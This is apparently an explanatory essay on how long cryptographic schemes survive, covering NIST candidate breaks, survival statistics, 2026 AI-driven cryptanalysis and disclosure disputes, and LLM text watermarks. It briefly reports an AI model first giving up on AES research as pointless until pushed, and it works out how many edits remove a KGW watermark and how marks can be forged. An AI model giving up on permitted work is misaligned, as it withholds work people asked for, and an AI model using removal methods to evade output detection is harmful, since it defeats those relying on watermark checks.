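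It is also hard to judge how much scrutiny a scheme has received. Kani's theorem had been in print for 14 years when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH. Decru came to the attack while trying to build on the protocol, and Castryck told Quanta Magazine that once they had found Kani's paper, they worked out the attack in a day or two. Costello guessed that far fewer people could explain SIKE's underlying problem than the main lattice problem. So eleven years without progress may have involved much less searching than eleven years on a more familiar problem.

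In an article that StatNano (2022) republished, the cryptographer Christopher Peikert noted that serious attacks usually come soon after a scheme is proposed, come in stages, or weaken the scheme without destroying it. The attack on SIKE fit none of these patterns. SIKE's warning interval was zero, and its exposure interval was close to zero only because the break came before NIST had standardised it.

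### Rainbow: a weekend on a laptop

Rainbow was a signature scheme from 2005 that reached the third round as a finalist. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and forging a signature means solving them. The signer can do this easily because the equations have a layered structure, which the public key disguises. In 2022 Ward Beullens found that the hidden layers produce extra, simpler relations. Adding these to the public equations makes them much easier to solve. The attack recovered a key in 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop (Bernstein 2023, *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*).

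Rainbow's users had slightly more notice than SIKE's. Costello's 2021 paper mentions that one of the finalists had just suffered a significant blow, and cites earlier work by Beullens on Rainbow. This warning came about a year before the scheme failed, after it had kept its reputation for some fifteen years. Both schemes failed because someone found a new way of looking at a familiar object, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

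### Half the candidates, and a third of the chosen ones

SIKE and Rainbow are famous partly because they got so far before they were broken, so judging how common such failures are requires counting across the whole field. Daniel Bernstein's paper does this for the 69 submissions.

He calls a submission broken if someone has publicly shown that its smallest version is easier to attack than AES-128. His totals cover attacks known by November 2023, and they are minimums because he counts doubtful cases as unbroken. The last row below is the difference between the two rows above it.

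| Group of submissions | Number | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those posted in 2017 | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round in January 2019 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round but rejected by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Most of these failures were severe. Researchers carried out attacks on 20 of the 33 schemes, in some cases in under a second. For the other 13, they estimated how many operations an attack would take, from 2^35 for a scheme called Lepton to 2^121 for EMBLEM. None of the attacks used a quantum computer, although the purpose of the competition was to find schemes that could resist one.

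The third row is surprising because the schemes NIST's experts picked have failed more often than the ones they turned down, even though the experts had studied the candidates for a year and said that security mattered most. Bernstein calculates that choosing 28 of the 48 schemes at random would do this badly less than 1% of the time.

That figure overstates the case. Given the 12 broken schemes, a random choice of 28 would include at least 10 of them about 4% of the time. Bernstein points out that the failures were also not independent. One line of attack broke four of the chosen schemes because all four relied on the same mathematics, and another broke two closely related schemes that had merged into one entry. Counting each of these groups as a single scheme leaves 6 failures among 24 chosen and 2 among 20 rejected, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time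 in five. Bernstein also helped design several of the competing submissions and is a persistent critic of NIST. His data don't establish that expert selection does harm, but they make it hard to believe that it reduced the risk to a few per cent.

He suggests two explanations without choosing between them. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may tend to be weaker. Or attackers may have concentrated on the schemes still in contention, which would make the rejected ones look safer than they are. The second possibility applies to any record of failures, because a scheme that nobody attacks is never recorded as broken.

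### How to count schemes that have not failed yet

A share such as 33 out of 69 is a useful summary when every scheme is the same age. When their ages differ, the share broken so far underestimates how many will eventually fail, because some schemes are only a few years old. The average age at which broken schemes failed also underestimates how long schemes last, because it leaves out the unbroken ones.

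Survival analysis deals with this by treating an unbroken scheme as a censored observation. If a scheme is 8 years old and unbroken, its lifetime is unknown but certainly longer than 8 years. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses exactly that much information. At each age when a break occurs, one takes the schemes that reached that age unbroken and works out the fraction that got past it. Multiplying these fractions gives the estimated chance of surviving to any age:

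S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The product has one factor for each age up to t at which at least one scheme broke. In that factor, d is the number of schemes that broke at that age, and n is the number still under observation just before it.

In an example with five imaginary schemes, A breaks at age 4, C at 10 and D at 16. B is unbroken but only 7 years old, and E is unbroken at 25.

| Age | What happens | Schemes under observation | Fraction surviving | Running estimate |
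|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A breaks | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 7 | B's record ends, unbroken | 4 | no change | 0.80 |
| 10 | C breaks | 3 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 16 | D breaks | 2 | 1/2 | 0.27 |

The estimated chance that a scheme lasts more than 16 years is 27%. Two of the five schemes are unbroken, but using 40% as the estimate would assume that B, which has survived only seven years so far, will last more than 16. Leaving B out gives 25%, but ignores the evidence from those seven years.

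The method assumes that schemes with short records are otherwise like those with long ones. In cryptography that is questionable, because short records belong to new schemes, whose designers have read about the old failures. But new schemes may also rest on less familiar mathematics, which would make them more likely to fail.

### The GAUGE chronology

Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, applied this method to real schemes. They list 22 "assumption generations", each a particular mathematical problem or design that cryptographers began to rely on in a given year. Ten had broken by 2025, at ages from 6 to 22 years, and twelve had not. The estimate can be rebuilt by hand from their list:

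| Age at break | What broke | Still under observation | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Merkle-Hellman, SFLASH | 22 | 0.909 |
| 9 | GGH | 19 | 0.861 |
| 11 | SIDH | 17 | 0.811 |
| 12 | MD5 | 15 | 0.757 |
| 13 | NTRUSign | 14 | 0.703 |
| 14 | MD4 | 12 | 0.644 |
| 15 | Matsumoto-Imai/HFE | 11 | 0.585 |
| 17 | Rainbow | 9 | 0.520 |
| 22 | SHA-1 | 7 | 0.446 |

On this record, a new scheme has roughly a 45% chance of lasting more than 22 years. The ten broken entries failed at an average age of 12.5 years, so an estimate that ignored the survivors would have been much more pessimistic. Gupta and Rana give a wide 95% interval, about 26% to 77%, and write that ten breaks are enough to demonstrate the method but too few for statistical power.

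Several of the dates are open to dispute. The list says NTRUSign broke at age 13, but it dates the scheme to 2003 and the attack paper to 2012, which makes the age 9. It says MD4 broke in 2004, but Electric Coin Company dates the first collision attack to 1995, when MD4 was 5. For SHA-1 it uses the 2017 collision, and counting from the theoretical break of 2005 instead would make the age 10. Making all three changes barely affects the estimated share of schemes surviving at 22 years, which goes from 0.446 to 0.480. But the share surviving at 10 years drops from 0.86 to 0.72, and the age by which half the schemes have failed falls from 22 to 17, so the choice of dates matters when using the curve to judge a young scheme.

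The estimates also depend on which schemes are listed. The list has no block ciphers. Adding AES as a survivor raises the 22-year estimate to 0.48, and adding DES too, with a break at 21, brings it back to 0.44. The lack of early failures is a more serious gap. Only two of Bernstein's 33 broken submissions, SIKE (listed as SIDH) and Rainbow, appear among the 22 entries. The earliest break on the list comes at age 6, but 21 of the 69 submissions failed in little more than a year of public attack. The GAUGE curve therefore describes schemes that became prominent enough for somebody to list them, and an untested design faces much worse odds in its first year or two.

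The survival rate also depends on whether we count assumptions or key lengths, since a list of key lengths would show far more failures. Discrete logarithms are listed as unbroken after about 50 years, but Costello recounts that the sizes Diffie and Hellman first had in mind, around 200 bits, became breakable within three years, when Leonard Adleman found a faster algorithm. Users moved to larger numbers, and the assumption survived. RSA has a similar history.

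Some of the ten breaks share a technique. Gupta and Rana attribute the breaks of MD4 and MD5 to the same 2004 work by Wang's team, and the SHA-1 collision built on that team's methods. Attacks that recover the secret key from a collection of signatures broke both GGH and NTRUSign. Counting each shared technique once leaves about seven separate discoveries, so an interval that treats the ten breaks as independent is too narrow.

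The pooled figure of 45% also averages over families of schemes with very different prospects, so it may not describe any one family well. All three multivariate schemes on the list have been broken, but none of those based on factoring, discrete logarithms, error-correcting codes or learning with errors (a lattice problem) have been.

A scheme's family history might then help predict its failure. Gupta and Rana tested this by fitting a model to breaks before 2015 and checking it on later ones. Family history raised the predicted risk for NTRUSign, SHA-1 and Rainbow, but not for SIDH, which had no broken relatives. NTRUSign counts as a later break only because of its doubtful date. Without it, the model has two successes and one miss.

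### What has lasted, and in which respect

In the strict sense AES has been broken since 2011, when three cryptographers published an attack on AES-128 that takes about 2^126 operations, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. The attack would still take a million fast key-search machines more than two trillion years. Gupta and Rana still cite it as the reference attack in 2026. SHA-1's theoretical break led to a collision in twelve years, but AES's has so far not led to a practical attack. SIKE had no theoretical break before it collapsed. A published weakness is useful evidence that a scheme will fail, but some weaknesses never lead to a practical attack, and a scheme can fail without a weakness being published first.

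SHA-2, published in 2001, has kept its collision resistance, and other hash functions of its generation have also done well. Electric Coin Company's 2017 survey covers 21 hash functions. Of the 12 designed before 2000, it rates 9 as unsafe against collisions and 2 as doubtful. None of the 9 designed from 2000 onwards had lost its collision resistance. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, who wrote the survey, wonders whether designers had finally learned how to make secure hash functions or whether this was just a 17-year lull.

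Even the old hash functions, except Snefru, still resist inversion, which means working back from a hash to an input. Part of the reason is that resistance to inversion starts with a far larger margin than resistance to collisions. Because of the birthday paradox, a brute-force search needs only about 2^64 attempts to find a collision in a 128-bit hash, but about 2^128 to invert it.

The survey's conclusion depends partly on which attacks it counts. It includes an attack only if the computation multiplied by the memory is less than the work of a brute-force search. Published attacks invert MD4 with 2^95 operations and MD5 with 2^123, but the survey leaves them out because both need so much memory. Judged by operations alone, both functions are theoretically broken for this property too. Neither attack is close to practical, and the MD5 attack saves only 5 bits over brute force.

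A phone can find collisions in MD5, but inverting it is still infeasible more than thirty years after its publication. A forecaster who predicted when MD5 would fail, without specifying which property, would have been badly wrong about one of the two.

The same applies to encryption. HILA5, another of the 69 submissions, claimed to stay secure even if an attacker could submit messages and watch how the recipient reacted. Researchers broke that claim with fewer than 6,000 queries, so Bernstein lists HILA5 as broken. Another tally recorded HILA5 as claiming security only against eavesdroppers and does not count it as broken. The attack on SIKE was similarly specific. It depends on the extra points that SIDH publishes, and CSIDH, a younger isogeny scheme, is still among the survivors in the GAUGE chronology. A forecast needs to specify the scheme, the property at stake and what the attacker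 is allowed to do.

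## How AI systems are changing the speed of codebreaking

SIKE went unbroken for eleven years, but once Castryck and Decru had found the right theorem, breaking it took a day or two of work. The dates in the historical record therefore depend partly on what a small profession happened to study. During 2026, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, began to do research of this kind. They can work around the clock, in as many copies as somebody will pay for, so the time it took to break past schemes may be a poor guide to how long schemes will last now.

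### HAWK: 60 hours and $100,000

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme that reached the third round of a competition NIST opened in 2022 to find more signature schemes. It relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. Cryptographers call this task the Lattice Isomorphism Problem.

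An automorphism is a transformation that moves a grid's points but leaves the grid as a whole unchanged, like a quarter turn of a square grid. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of automorphism would help an attacker against HAWK, but had not shown whether anyone could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found one. The automorphism speeds up the search for the key, but the search still takes exponential time, so longer keys restore the lost security.

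The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, and usage fees were roughly $100,000. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one dismissed the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

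The $100,000 is the price of discovering an attack, whereas the prices recorded for SHA-1 and DES were for running attacks that were already known. Nobody could have quoted a price for the discoveries made by Wang's team or by Castryck and Decru.

The table gives the HAWK results and others that Anthropic announced on the same day, 28 July 2026. The HAWK-512 figures come from *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026), and the HAWK-256 running time comes from The Hacker News (2026).

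| Target | Version attacked | Best attack before | Best attack after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Full scheme, smallest size | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations: 3 hours 42 minutes on 96 processor cores |
| HAWK-512 | Full scheme | 2^128 operations (design target) | At most 2^108, possibly 2^81 |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Far out of reach | 200 to 800 times faster, still far out of reach |
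| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 operations | Under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | 2^90 decryptions | Practical |

At the speed of that 96-core server, the old attack on HAWK-256 would have taken about 28,000 years. But HAWK-256 is a toy version, so the result for HAWK-512 matters more. Against an adversary who can do 2^85 operations a year, HAWK-512's security margin has fallen from 43 bits to at most 23, and to zero if the speculative figure is right. The confirmed losses are 26 bits out of 64 for HAWK-256 and 20 out of 128 for HAWK-512, both smaller than the halving of effective key size that Anthropic describes.

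Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and posted it to NIST's public mailing list when it published the work. HAWK was still a candidate at the end of July, according to The Hacker News. Its prospects are poor because, by Anthropic's estimate, HAWK's keys would have to double in size, and much of its appeal was that it was compact. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the break exposed no users.

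### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 has ten rounds of scrambling, and cryptanalysts have been attacking a seven-round version for many years.

The best attacks on it work from both ends. The attacker computes a large table of possible intermediate results in advance, then works from the observed data toward the middle and looks for a match. In the earlier attack, the attacker had to repeat the lookup for each of 256 possible values at one stage. Mythos found a fingerprint of the intermediate results that is the same for all 256 values, so the lookup no longer has to be repeated. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other savings made up for that.

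The gain is 8 to 10 bits, but nobody can carry out the attack because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, about 6 × 10^32 bytes. The best attack on the full ten rounds is unchanged.

How the model found the attack is more informative than the result. Its first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied for anything to be left to find. The researcher replied with a few short prompts insisting on original research, and the model produced the main idea three days after the last one. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the attack was correct. They could test the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack exists only on paper, so they could check it only as fast as people can work.

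Anthropic published its successes but has not said how many other schemes it attacked without success. It does report that the same model found improvements of less than tenfold in attacks on SHA-1, the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash function Poseidon.

### Testing models on 191 schemes

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between universities and Anthropic, systematically tests what AI models can and cannot break. It has 191 tasks, each built around one cryptographic scheme, and most of the schemes are entries in four NIST competitions. The model receives a scheme's source code and must write a program that defeats the scheme in a precisely defined way, such as recovering the secret key or producing a collision. The benchmark then reruns the program with fresh secrets, so a plausible but wrong argument gets no credit.

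The first tier holds 49 schemes with published practical attacks, including SIKE. Five models each broke between 32 and 42 of them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, broke the fewest, at 65%. Because the attacks were already published, the models may have succeeded in some cases by remembering them. The researchers checked the models' working and found that in many cases the model had used a different attack or a variant of the known one.

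The researchers found no published practical attack on the other 142 schemes. The models broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of the encryption scheme SpoC with the same two queries, and one exposed an error in the published security proof of KINDI, another NIST entry. Some of the other breaks were less impressive because they exploited gaps in a scheme's specification rather than its mathematics. The models also broke 24 to 61 deliberately weakened variants, a few of which had accidental flaws because a language model had helped to create them.

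These 6 to 12 schemes bear on Bernstein's concern that NIST's rejected candidates may look safe only because nobody attacks them. A machine broke between 4% and 8% of the supposed survivors in its first serious look at them. This is a minimum, because the benchmark counts only attacks that run to completion, which would exclude Wang's 2005 attack on SHA-1.

### Will symmetric ciphers hold?

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the BLAKE family of hash functions, welcomed Anthropic's July results but does not expect language models to break AES, SHA-3 or BLAKE3, mainly because these designs have almost no mathematical structure to exploit. Public-key schemes, unlike symmetric ciphers and hash functions, need a clean mathematical relationship between their two keys, and an attacker may find an unexpected way to exploit it. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of additions, bit rotations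 and bitwise comparisons, chosen so that each operation disrupts any pattern the others might leave. Aumasson quotes a similar argument from *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), in which Matthew Green doubts that many more hours of raw intelligence will untangle operations like these.

Aumasson adds that nearly all attacks on symmetric designs are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a small change in the input affects the output. Researchers have explored this technique for decades, so he thinks a wholly new class of attack is unlikely. He also considers Mythos's failure to find anything stronger against AES more significant than the attack it did find.

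Newer work weakens part of this argument. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) reports thirteen practical attacks that teams of AI agents found on reduced versions of Keccak, the design underlying SHA-3, and of hash functions built from AES. Xiaoyun Wang, whose team broke MD5, is a co-author. The agents found a collision in a six-round version of Keccak that had been an open public challenge for fifteen years, and a collision attack on seven-round AES hashing that runs in nine seconds on a laptop. Model fees for all thirteen results came to less than $1,000, excluding the cost of the computers that ran the attacks.

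Liu and colleagues also noticed that models tend to give up on a route when the literature describes it as blocked, as Mythos did at first with AES. They assigned one agent to encourage the others and had separate agents check the work without seeing the original reasoning. Well-studied ciphers may therefore owe some of their resistance to a shared belief that they are not worth attacking.

None of these results breaks a full symmetric design. SHA-3 uses 24 rounds and has a larger internal state than the six-round challenge, and the AES collisions do not reveal anyone's key. Aumasson's forecast for symmetric ciphers has held so far, and its reasoning implies that structured public-key schemes are the ones at risk. He did not draw that conclusion himself. He wrote that language models would not break any established scheme, a broader claim that was in doubt four months later.

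### 30 November: the lattice papers

On 28 November the Guardian reported that AI companies were holding back significant findings about cryptography. As rumours spread, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such findings. Two days later Anthropic published papers on lattices. It had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, gives this chronology and notes that the work came from unreleased Claude models.

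The main paper concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's principal post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures. Both are fast because they use lattices with extra algebraic structure. The paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as n^(O(log n)) when the number of structured components is fixed and n is the size of each one. This grows much more slowly than an exponential function.

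At the sizes used in practice, the slow growth does not help an attacker. The standards set n to 256, whose logarithm to base 2 is 8, so the formula comes to 256^(8c), or 2^(64c), where c is a constant that the O notation hides. CIRG estimates that even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which makes c at least 15 or so. Known attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible. Doubling n would multiply the exponent by only about 1.3, whereas cryptographers had expected it to roughly double. However, the stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add more components instead.

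This does not beat the best attack on the two standards, so it is not even a theoretical break of them. It does weaken the argument for trusting them, much as Dobbertin's 1996 collision did for MD5. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will matter at real key sizes. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. CIRG counts that as evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. It recommends that organisations keep adopting the NIST standards, at the highest security level they can support, and combine them with schemes based on different mathematics.

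### 2 to 5 December: findings without details

Two days later, ONCD, NSA and CISA reported separate discoveries, disclosed by AI companies, that affect cryptography in current use. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms, or say what resources an attack would require. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

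On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that both companies, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic schemes on which internet security depends. These flaws are mathematical and do not come from mistakes in anyone's software. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name any algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

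Everything more specific is inference or hearsay. Most of it points to 256-bit elliptic curves, including the NIST curve P-256 and an alternative, Curve25519, which together protect a large share of web connections.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reached this conclusion within hours by reading the NSA's technical advisory closely. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) points out that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. It did not object to RSA and accepted both RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. He infers that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a quantum computer to run it.

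Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the same list would have appeared with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also note that the agency had not approved any of the listed algorithms for national security systems. The list alone is therefore weak evidence of a new attack.

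Schneier made a similar inference and then reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

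The best public evidence may be a planned change to the Chrome web browser. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certification authorities whose keys use P-256. Visitors to the affected sites will see a full-page warning. A quantum computer would also threaten P-384 and RSA, so fear of quantum computers does not explain why Google singled out P-256. Google acted as a company would if it believed someone had broken P-256, though it does not say that anyone has.

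The attack has lowered the security level by an unknown amount. Schneier thinks it almost certainly does not expose working systems, which would make it a theoretical break. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" could describe a break that is already practical, but only barely, and that only a few organisations could afford.

Confirmation would also change the survival record. Cryptographers proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, so it would have failed at age 41. The oldest break in the GAUGE chronology came at age 22, so a failure this late would show that long survival protects less than the pooled survival curve implied. But if larger elliptic curves remain secure, a list that counts mathematical assumptions might record no failure, as with discrete logarithms.

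### New deadlines

Officials responded by speeding up a migration that was already under way. The NSA told the owners of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms, identify equipment they cannot update and move to post-quantum schemes immediately. NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published results, and told organisations to speed up their migration "aggressively", starting with critical systems. Soghoian notes that NIST did not name any of the older algorithms it plans to deprecate sooner.

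In June 2026, President Trump changed the federal deadline for moving to quantum-resistant encryption through Executive Order 14412, but reports disagree about the new deadline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the date for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin write that agencies still have until 2035 overall, with earlier deadlines, including one in 2030, for their most valuable systems.

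| Deadline | What has to change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems | Otto |
| 15 March 2027 | Certification authorities' P-256 keys, for Chrome | Google |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 2029 | Google's own systems | Otto |
| 2030 | Key agreement in US agencies' high-value systems | Matishak and Martin |
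| 1 January 2031 | Highest-priority systems in the UK | Hurst |
| 2031 | Signatures in US agencies' high-value systems | Matishak and Martin |
| 2035 | Remaining US agency systems (2030 in Otto's account) | Matishak and Martin |

The companies that know the details of the findings have given themselves months to update their systems, while the public timetables still run for years. This may only be because technology companies can update their systems more easily. It could also mean that these companies take the findings more seriously than the official wording suggests.

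### The dispute over secrecy

In July Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate effects on real systems, and called on governments, academics and industry to work out an answer. By December they had not agreed on a procedure.

Anthropic and OpenAI say their silence gives defenders time. They reported the weaknesses to the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials about what to disclose. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, similarly argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She points out that a mathematical breakthrough need not break any working system, and that rumour had made the situation seem far worse than the published evidence warranted.

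Soghoian objects that the silence caused much of the alarm. Civilian organisations have only hints to go on when planning an expensive migration, while the people who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Academics who speak out could lose access to the most important event of their careers. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, which no public evidence settles. The government has a process for deciding when to disclose security flaws, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics.

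Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. The public already knows that a mathematical weakness exists and that a model can find it, and Chrome's announcement suggests where to look. Anyone with a capable model can use this information to guide a search. Schneier reports that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop working on cryptography. He expects this to help for only a few months, until open models catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

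CIRG has asked AI companies to report which systems they tried to break, which ones they could not break and how much effort they put into each, which would not require publishing an attack. Failed attacks are rarely published, so nobody outside the companies can currently tell how much machine effort, if any, a scheme has survived. The discovery dates of the new findings are also secret, so historians may never be able to measure the warning interval.

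### What happens to the old intervals

HAWK had been under review for two years, or about 17,500 hours, and Mythos needed 60 hours, a ratio of nearly 300 to one. At that ratio, SHA-1's twelve-year warning interval would have lasted about fifteen days.

The comparison is too crude to use as a forecast. HAWK's reviewers did not work on it continuously, and the ratio for HAWK comes from a success that Anthropic chose to publish. SHA-1's interval depended on hardware prices as well as ideas, and Mythos improved the attack on SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. So far, AI has sped up codebreaking most for schemes with rich mathematical structure or that have received little attention, and only slightly for symmetric designs that specialists have studied for decades.

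Past survival has also become weaker evidence, because a machine may now do as much analysis of a scheme in a week as specialists had time for in ten years. Forecasters therefore have to consider how much effort attackers have made, as well as how many years have passed. AI models have sped up the work that follows a discovery much less. People still need weeks to check an attack that nobody can run, and years to replace equipment. If the time between warning and practical break shrinks while withdrawal takes as long as before, schemes will stay in use for longer after they are broken in practice. Many SHA-1 users were not ready even after twelve years of warning, whereas Chrome's announcement gives certification authorities with P-256 keys 102 days.

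## Watermarks: removal and forgery

A text watermark depends on a secret key, as a cipher does, but its signal is in ordinary words that anyone can change. An attacker may therefore be able to remove the watermark without learning anything about the key.

### How a secret key marks a text

The scheme that most later work builds on, usually called KGW, comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The watermark steps in just before the model picks:

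1. A hash function combines the secret key with the previous token to produce a seed for a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. The model picks its next token at random, using the adjusted probabilities.

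With γ = ½ and δ = 2, a model choosing between two equally likely words, one green and one red, picks the green one 88% of the time. When one word is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the boost changes almost nothing. This protects the quality of the text but leaves only a faint watermark in computer code and short factual answers.

The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, G, among the total, T. Someone writing without the key should hit the green list a fraction γ of the time, so the detector computes how many standard deviations the count lies above that:

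z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

### A 200-word example

If each word counts as one token and γ is ½, an unmarked passage of 200 words should have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 marked passages of this length and found 159.5 green words on average, so z = 59.5 / 7.07 = 8.4. They set the detection threshold at z = 4, which takes 129 green words, and detected 98.4% of the marked passages. By the formula, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages would reach that threshold. The true rate is somewhat higher, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), because the formula is an approximation. Repeated phrases also inflate the score unless the detector counts each one once.

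Suppose someone who doesn't know the key replaces a fraction f of the words at random. Each new word has an even chance of being green. It also changes the seed for the next word, which then has an even chance of being green too. A word is therefore certain to keep its original colour only if both it and the word before it are left unchanged, which has probability (1 − f)². The expected score is 8.4 × (1 − f)².

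| Words changed | Expected green words | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 159.5 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 148 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 138 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 129 | 4.1 |
| 40% | 121 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 115 | 2.1 |

With random edits, the score falls to the threshold when about 31% of the words have changed. Someone who knew the lists would need only 16 changes out of 200, if each one turned two green words red. Length helps the defender, because z grows with the square root of T. An 800-word passage would start at nearly 17, and someone editing at random would have to change about half of it to reach the threshold.

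### SynthID in text and images

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has watermarked the output of Gemini models since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would carry a version of it to comply with the EU AI Act. SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a tournament, which *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes step by step. The key and the last few tokens define a series of scoring functions, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. The model draws a pool of candidate tokens from its usual probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate in each pair with the higher score on the first function advances to the next round, which uses the second function, and this continues until one token is left. The detector averages the scores over the whole text. The average is about ½ for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

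In the configuration that providers report using, the tournament leaves the probability of any single response unchanged, but this weakens the signal. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version on two open-weight models, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text. The detector caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, and on code it did little better than chance. It therefore missed most of the 200-token passages even though nobody had edited them. The deployed systems may do better, but their settings are secret and outsiders cannot test them. Anthropic also warns that six of its older models may not reliably carry the mark when a user changes the sampling settings.

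SynthID for images uses two trained neural networks, one to alter the finished picture imperceptibly and the other to detect the alteration. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the detector should still find the mark after someone crops, compresses, filters or screenshots the picture. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Android Authority, 2026) notes that OpenAI has also adopted SynthID for images. In August, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reported that users can now remove Google's visible label, while the invisible mark stays. Other schemes mark the random noise from which an image generator starts, which spreads the signal through the whole picture.

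### Two failures with different victims

Removing a watermark harms whoever relies on the detector, such as a platform that filters synthetic media or a teacher who reads an essay. Forging one harms people whose genuine work now looks artificial, and also the provider, which may be blamed for text it didn't generate.

*The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) demonstrates the harms of both removal and forgery on one system, a fake-voice detector trained on examples in which the fakes carried a watermark. The detector learned to treat the watermark as evidence of fakery. Removing the watermark from a fake therefore helped it pass as real, and adding the watermark to a real voice made it look fake.

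A digital signature is designed only to prevent forgery, and anyone can delete it from a document. A watermark is also supposed to resist deletion, which makes forgery easier. A mark that survives light editing also survives an edit that inserts a false or offensive sentence. A mark can also mislead without forgery. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the mark, since Claude chose every word, and that the detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

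### The argument that removal is always possible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without clearly lowering the quality of the content. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether one response to a prompt is as good as another. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and can, with enough repetition, lead from any good response to any other.

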